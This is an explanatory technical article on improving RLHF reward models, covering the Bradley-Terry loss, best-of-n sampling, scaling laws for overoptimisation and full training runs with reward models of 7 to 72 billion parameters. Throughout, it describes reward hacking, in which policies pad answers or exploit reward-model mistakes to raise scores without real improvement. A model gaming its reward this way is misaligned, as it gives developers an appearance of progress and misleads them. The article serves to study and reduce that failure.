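# Improving Reward Models for RLHF: Size, Fine-Grained Rewards, Tools and Model Merging

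## How a reward model is trained, used and tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, for example when a reply should be tactful or a summary clear. Annotators compare answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores. RLHF became famous through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on raw text.

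The reward model takes the annotators' place during the longest part of this process, which involves far more answers than people could read. The language model is liable to learn the reward model's mistakes, which is why so much research has gone into building better reward models.

### The starting model and the preference pairs

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example questions and answers, one token (a word or part of a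 word) at a time, until it reliably replies in that form. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for the policy, the usual name for the language model being trained. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy.

Developers next build preference pairs. They collect two or more responses to each prompt, and annotators, or now often another language model, pick the better one. Each record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Because these pairs share a prompt, the reward model can easily overfit to it. OpenAI weighted the pairs so that prompts with many responses would not dominate.

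A preference pair shows which response was preferred, but not why or by how much. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to recover some of this information by adding a margin to the training loss for strong preferences. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk at larger scale.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual reward model is itself a language model with a different ending. Developers add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To train it on comparisons they borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which converts a difference in scores into a probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$:

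$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability of the correct order is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.31 and the loss would rise to about 1.17. Training pushes the scores toward the correct order in proportion to the probability of the wrong order, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. It therefore changes the parameters most on pairs in the wrong order and very little on pairs with a wide, correct gap.

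The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. A poem that scores 1.2 on one prompt is also not necessarily better than a proof that scores 0.9 on another, because the loss only compares responses to the same prompt.

### Training the policy against the scores

With the reward model fixed, the policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to maximise

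$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in its training runs, so a response with a log-ratio of 20 nats loses one point of reward. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of responses, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's responses become less like them.

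Two algorithms come up often for this step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward with the prediction of another learned model, makes outputs that beat the prediction more likely, and uses clipping to limit the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't need this additional model because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative that trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

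There is also a way to use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces $n$ responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This too moves the output away from the reference policy, and by an amount that follows from $n$ alone. Rank every possible response by its score, so that a random response has a rank $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws then has density $n u^{n-1}$ in place of 1, and the KL divergence works out as

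$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is about 1.8 nats, and for $n = 1{,}000$ about 5.9. The formula assumes that no two draws tie. If the same response can be drawn twice, it gives an upper bound. Best-of-n is therefore a gentle form of optimisation that takes a lot of compute. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than 60 times as much compute and adds about four nats.

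### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

Training pushes up the proxy reward, the score from the reward model in use. Developers want to raise the gold reward, the score from whatever standard the reward model imitates, ideally people's considered judgement. Asking people about every response is too expensive for most experiments, so researchers often use a stronger or separate model as the gold standard and treat its scores as the truth.

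At first the proxy and gold rewards usually rise together. Overoptimisation is the stage when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls. By then the policy has learned to produce features that raise the proxy reward without improving the response.

Length is a common example. People often choose the more thorough of two answers, and thorough answers tend to be longer, so length predicts the annotators' choices fairly well and a reward model learns to favor it. But the policy can pad an answer more easily than it can make one thorough. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes training runs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in which the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. The proxy reward doesn't reveal this problem, because it rises just as it would if the answers were improving.

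### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a number without explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement instead. It usually receives instructions, the prompt and two responses, writes about the merits of each response, and ends with a verdict in a fixed format from which a program reads the reward. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to do this, known as LLM-as-a-judge, while others train a model for the job.

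A generative reward model that writes out its reasons uses more computation per score, but it can work through a problem before scoring, and people can read its reasoning. That reasoning is sometimes poor even when the verdict is right, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls spurious correctness. In one example, a user froze during a presentation. One response offers sympathy and some advice in bullet points, and the other is a lecture on the amygdala. The reward model correctly chose the sympathetic response, but its stated reason was that bullet points are easier to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts could well learn to write bullet points.

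Lambert judges that generative reward models still tend to score lower than scalar ones on evaluations of reward models, and the benchmark results below mostly support this.

### Testing by accuracy

The quick way to test a reward model is to give it responses whose order is already known and count how often its scores agree with that order. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first public benchmark of this kind, *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing earns 50%. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still reports results on it, along with results on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model favors substance over style by pairing each better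 response with a worse but more polished one.

By 2025, the leading models were close to the maximum score on RewardBench, and many of its prompts came from evaluations that developers also use on finished language models, which risks contamination. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to address both problems. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that real users had put to chatbots. In five of the six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above all three incorrect ones, so random guessing earns 25%. These domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus (whether an answer stays on topic).

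The sixth domain, Ties, differs from the others in using prompts with more than one right answer. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer while keeping the gaps among them small. The final score is a plain average over the domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much in total as the 495 in Focus.

Models that led on the old benchmark scored 20 points or more lower on the new one. The best result in the original paper was 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of modest size. It scored 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instruction following, where many other strong models fell below 50%. A year later, 84.1% was still the highest score among the earlier systems listed in *Skill-RM* (2026), which proposes a new judge. *Skill-RM* also lists 82.3% for a 32-billion-parameter system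 that judges by written criteria, and about 70% for two generative reward models of the same size.

Some papers also report RewardBench 2 scores around 90%, which need to be interpreted with care. Lai and colleagues, for instance, split each four-way item into three separate pairs and left out Ties, which makes the test much easier.

### Testing by the policy that results

One way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and then evaluate the policy. This is the test that matters if the reward model's purpose is to train policies. However, it takes a full training run per reward model, and the result may not hold for other starting policies or settings.

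For best-of-n sampling, a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome almost well enough to replace the more resource-intensive test. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from the same language model on seven evaluations, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. This is perhaps unsurprising, since picking the best of 16 responses is much the same task as picking the best of four, as RewardBench 2 requires.

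With PPO, however, a higher benchmark score did not reliably lead to a better policy. The same group trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations. The weakest reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies than that. Malik and colleagues attribute these failures to reward models that were built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on a different distribution of prompts. They recommend applying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the top-ranked model itself.

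*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance after RLHF.

Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on each of two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks (74.7% and 74.1% on one of them). Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved while the other collapsed across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests. RRM-32B, the reward model used to train the policy that collapsed, reached its correct verdicts for bad reasons 59% of the time on that same benchmark, compared with 40% for the other model.

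Across all runs, plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with policy quality, while a stricter measure that also required a sound reason correlated at 0.92. The second figure is probably too high, because it rests on a handful of reward models, most of them built on the Qwen3 family, and because one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

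A different explanation is that some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with one prompt. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre response than the best one. Training on these correct rewards first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response, and the policy can stay there for an arbitrarily long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one, so an error that lowers the reward model's measured accuracy speeds up the policy's learning. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces have almost no effect.

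The analysis rests on strong simplifications, but the same paper also reports experiments that trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The experiments included a revised accuracy that does not penalize a wrong ordering when every rejected response scores below the policy's own average. This measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with that improvement, and in some settings the correlation was negative. The gold standard was another reward model, so the results may understate or overstate what human judges would have found. Still, together with the PPO results, they give good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of the policy's improvement. A gain in accuracy is a reason to try a reward model in training, but the reward model's value depends on how the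 policy then behaves.

The four main ways of improving a reward model each intervene at a different point:

| Improvement | What it alters | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | The size of the network | The same kind of training on a larger base model |
| Fine-grained rewards | The unit that receives a score | Scores for sentences, tokens or separate aspects of quality |
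| Tools | The information available when scoring | Search results or program output alongside the response |
| Model merging | The weights after training | One model made from the parameters of several |

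## Reward model size: an experiment from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

The most direct way to improve a reward model is to train a larger one. Larger language models do better at most tasks, so a larger reward model should predict preferences more accurately, and a policy should be able to train against it for longer before the gold reward starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the second expectation at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by measuring how the gold reward rises and falls during optimisation and how that curve changes with the reward model's size.

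### A gold model in place of annotators

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons, and they held out 10% of these to measure the loss.

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 examples. They left out two smaller models that predicted the labels hardly better than chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations. They optimised it against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and, separately, with PPO. Since a reward model's scores have no natural zero, they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0. They also scaled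 the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts are smooth enough to fit with a formula.

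### Two laws for the gold reward

The formulas use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward climbs and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which usually has the same letter.) The square root appears because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes that the improvement in expected true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, which is a theoretical reason to expect the square root here.

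The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it still fit when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. In the version of their paper published in 2023, they explain that they chose its form after seeing all the data, and tested only whether coefficients fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest. This formula also can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. A variant with $\log(1+d)$ would fix this, but it extrapolated much worse.

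They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which eventually rises roughly in proportion to $d$.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The best-of-n law is a parabola, so its peak is easy to find. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper prints $\alpha/2\beta$ for the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height.)

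Suppose that $\alpha = 1$, and that a larger reward model brings $\beta$ down from 0.4 to 0.3. These values are invented for illustration. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n then gives the number of samples at the peak:

| | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1.56 nats | 2.78 nats |
| Samples at the peak | about 12 | about 43 |
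| Gold reward at the peak | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Samples at which the gold reward is back to zero | about 1,400 | about 180,000 |

Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter raises the maximum gold reward by a third and makes drawing too many samples much less harmful. Drawing 1,400 samples per prompt eliminates the entire gain with the first reward model, but still yields a gold reward of about 0.625 with the second, which equals the first model's maximum.

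For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Because the ratio of the coefficients is in the exponent, a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. With the same invented values, it would move from about 20 nats to about 106. The fitted coefficients for the two methods differ, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but the contrast does reflect the experiments, in which PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it.

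Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a lot. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the two rewards but then reached a higher peak gold reward.

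### Which coefficients changed with size

With best-of-n, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. With PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fit every size, and only $\beta$ changed. In both cases, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Going from 3 million to 3 billion parameters therefore made PPO's gold reward fall off less, but didn't change the term that drives its initial climb.

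Gao and colleagues explain this with two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the first version, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise. Selecting high proxy scores then selects partly for lucky noise, and if everything is normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

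for each point of proxy reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is illusory. The gold reward never falls, though, however hard one optimises. Noise of this kind can make $\alpha$ smaller but can't produce a peak.

The second version concerns responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as far longer answers. Gao and colleagues expect that failures of this kind are mainly responsible for $\beta$. If so, a larger reward model scores unfamiliar responses more accurately. This is an interpretation of fitted coefficients, which the experiment didn't test separately.

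The experiment may overstate the benefit of size. Gao and colleagues warn in the published version that a synthetic gold model gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, so part of its advantage could come from sharing the gold model's mistakes. Those mistakes count as accuracy in this experiment but would be errors if people were judging. The smallest proxies would have benefited less from shared mistakes.

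The general pattern also holds outside OpenAI's models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced it with open models from the Pythia family and a different gold model, although its best-of-n runs needed 25% label noise to make the overoptimisation easy to see. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with DPO, which uses no separate reward model.

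### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

A larger reward model helps little without enough comparisons to train it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size stayed close to the loss from random guessing ($\ln 2 \approx 0.693$). Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues tested whether proxies trained on small datasets did poorly only because they had too few training steps. Averaged across proxy sizes, four passes over 2,000 comparisons hardly improved on one pass, lowering the loss from 0.686 to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Surprisingly, larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons than smaller ones to get past the threshold. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say it may be an artefact of their setup.

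They also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whether the low loss came from more parameters or more data. The best-of-n results at $n = 1{,}000$ weakly supported this. If that is right, size and data are partly interchangeable, and a developer can increase whichever is cheaper.

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly identical. So the larger policy exploited the reward model's mistakes no more than the smaller one did. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger policies gained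 less from training against a fixed reward model, using policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which developers include to prevent overoptimisation, did not measurably change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They set the penalty to zero in their main PPO runs and then tried several other values. A stronger penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. It also made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but stopping the run early could do the same. They caution that their findings on the penalty may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO itself also limits the size of each update, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

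Another option is to collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d) + \beta_{\text{RL}}\, d\log k$$

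The last term, the benefit of the extra rounds, grows only with the logarithm of their number. The formula must become inaccurate when the rounds are very short, because the law fails near $d = 0$. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their law and did not run the experiment.

### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

The coefficients changed less neatly with the amount of data than with the number of parameters, and Gao and colleagues offered no law for data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the policy may have from the reference policy, they find that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

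$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They prove this for a simplified world in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of these responses relevant. The policy sees the comparisons and picks a relevant response, and its gain $\Delta$ is the amount by which its average gold reward exceeds that of the reference policy. The exact upper bound is

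$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound has two parts because two separate limits apply, one of which is the divergence budget. Drawing $N$ responses and keeping the best uses about $\log N$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses. The best of $N$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ when $N = e^K$. The formal proof covers every policy within the budget, including those that don't sample this way. It uses a standard inequality to show that $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

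The information in the comparisons also limits the policy's gain. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and about $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one outside this set earns only the average reward. However large its divergence budget, the policy is effectively choosing among about $2pM$ candidates, and the same fact about normal draws limits its gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

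Adding candidates helps so little because extreme values are rare. The best of 100 normal draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages about 3.9.

To show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once. This uses all $M$ comparisons and ranks the whole set. The policy then draws a random group of about $e^K$ relevant responses from that set and picks the highest-ranked one. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works nearly as well, because the errors average out as the set grows.

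The result comes with a rule that the divergence budget should grow like $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's size. In this simplified setting, the comparisons set a ceiling that a better reward model can approach but not exceed. Gao and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their larger proxies learned more from the same 90,000 comparisons. But the setting leaves out what a language model learned before it saw any comparisons, and a larger model starts with more of that knowledge.

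The bound also doesn't describe the fall in gold reward after the peak. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers the gold reward. Real reward models are worse estimates, which is why the experiments used the peak of each gold-reward curve.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They came from a different model family than the gold model, and even the largest was less than a seventeenth of its size. The proxies and gold model are therefore less likely to share mistakes than those in the 2022 experiment.

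They took 1,000 prompts that real users had put to chatbots, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons to the full 300,000. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, chose among them by best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward for each dataset size. Finally, they fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to ten such peaks and compared four choices of $f$. The share of variation that each explained ($R^2$) under best-of-n was:

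| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the fit for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion one. For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The noise worsened the fits. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ then fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, both under best-of-n and under exponential tilting (0.949 against 0.947), which reweights the sampled responses to imitate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Neither difference was statistically significant. Aouad and colleagues suggest that with noisy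 labels, it takes more comparisons for the predicted pattern to appear clearly.

The data rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but are much less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. Over the whole range, $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root is close to a straight line over a doubling. Even with clean labels, the two forms were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy. The preference for the square root rests on the theory and on the clean-label runs with the two larger proxies, where it was significant under both methods. The choice matters mainly for extrapolation. With 100 times as much data, the square-root form would predict an additional gain 59% as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the logarithmic form would predict 74%.

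Either way, the returns diminish quickly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%. Raising it another 10% would take about 4.2 million comparisons in total. The gain itself may grow by a different percentage, because the fitted curve has a free constant $a$, but the shape is the same.

The smooth fit also suggests that the threshold of 2,000 comparisons was specific to the older models. About three of the ten datasets for the smallest proxy were at or below that size, and the curve passes close to them too.

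Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Hou and colleagues found that, for a given amount of reward model training data in mathematics, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. A developer who collected 500 times as many comparisons on the same few prompts would probably gain less than the law predicts.

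The theory fits the experiment only loosely. In the proof, comparisons help only with the responses that appear in them, but none of the evaluation prompts appeared in the training data. All of the measured gain therefore came from generalisation, which the proof represents by the single number $p$. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. It counts in the law's favor that it did well despite these mismatches, but its support comes more from the fits than from the proof.

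Both studies are limited because no person judged any of the responses. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes choose answers that only appear to do what they want. An experiment with a gold model can't measure the damage from this, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. The artificial noise in the 2026 experiment doesn't reproduce this problem, because it reverses labels independently and so averages out over many comparisons, while a preference for long or confident answers that annotators share would not.

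The 2026 study also involved no policy training. Best-of-n and exponential tilting both choose among responses that the reference policy has already produced. PPO can gradually move a policy toward responses that the reference policy would almost never give, where a reward model's scores are least reliable. Gao and colleagues did train policies with PPO, but in those runs they varied the amount of data for only one proxy, with 12 million parameters. It is therefore still unknown how the gain from PPO grows with the number of comparisons for a modern reward model.

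## Reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in full training runs

Gao and colleagues tested reward models of up to 3 billion parameters, and their gold standard was itself a reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA later did full training runs of one policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and tested the policy on public benchmarks of conversation, mathematics and code.

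### One policy and one recipe

The reward models all started from Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models with 7, 14, 32 or 72 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained each of them with the Bradley-Terry loss for one pass over 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 pairs came from two public datasets. To generate others, the team had one language model answer a prompt and a stronger one answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of it. They used the stronger model's answer as the rejected response, so a reward model could not get these pairs right by favoring the stronger model's answer.

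Accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% at 72 billion. The largest model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest. The starting model also mattered. A 14-billion-parameter reward model built on the newer Qwen3 scored 91.7%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model from the older family. NVIDIA suspects that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences.

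The policy was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a reasoning model that NVIDIA had already trained on mathematics and code. The team trained it with GRPO on prompts from the reward models' own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse. They left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because a program can check those answers more reliably than a reward model can. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a hard American mathematics competition, by about 2 points.

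NVIDIA measured conversational quality with ArenaHard, in which a strong language model compares the policy's answers to difficult user prompts with those of a baseline. ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the highest style-controlled score, and the length of its answers stayed much more stable than with the 7-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model gave longer answers as training went on and did substantially better on the ordinary score than on the style-controlled one, so part of its apparent improvement was padding.

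Training with the largest reward model also led to AIME25 accuracy about 3 points higher than training with the smallest, a difference of roughly one of the competition's 30 problems. On code, the difference was under 1 point. The improvement in mathematics is a little surprising, since none of the training prompts were mathematical. NVIDIA found that RLHF generally reduced repetition and wordiness, which helps a model finish its reasoning within a fixed number of tokens. A reward model that encourages longer answers would presumably give less of this benefit, but the team didn't test that explanation.

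The tenfold increase in size produced a better-behaved policy, a modest gain in mathematics and almost no gain in code. This result comes from one policy and one family of reward models, and gains may be smaller in other setups. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), average policy scores rose by only 0.6 points when a 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced a 13-billion-parameter one.

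As in the studies described earlier, a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy. NVIDIA guesses that once accuracy is above 90%, further gains matter less than whether the reward model has a weakness that the policy can exploit.

### Techniques that kept the smallest reward model usable

Early runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model collapsed, and NVIDIA extended them with several techniques, including the KL penalty and a change in how GRPO averages its loss. The token-level version weights every token in the batch equally, so a 900-token response has nine times the influence of a 100-token response. The sequence-level version averages within each response first, so both responses count equally. If long responses also tend to score high, the token-level version pushes the policy toward length much more strongly.

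The last technique was reward shaping. Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit, so one extreme score can dominate an update. NVIDIA subtracted the mean score of each group of responses, divided by the standard deviation and applied the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. A score one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.76 and a score two above becomes 0.96, so an extreme score has only slightly more effect than a good one.

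The table shows the best checkpoint of each run before it collapsed, along with a pair of runs that used the 72-billion-parameter reward model on a different policy:

| Reward model and policy | Techniques | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, training a 7B policy | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
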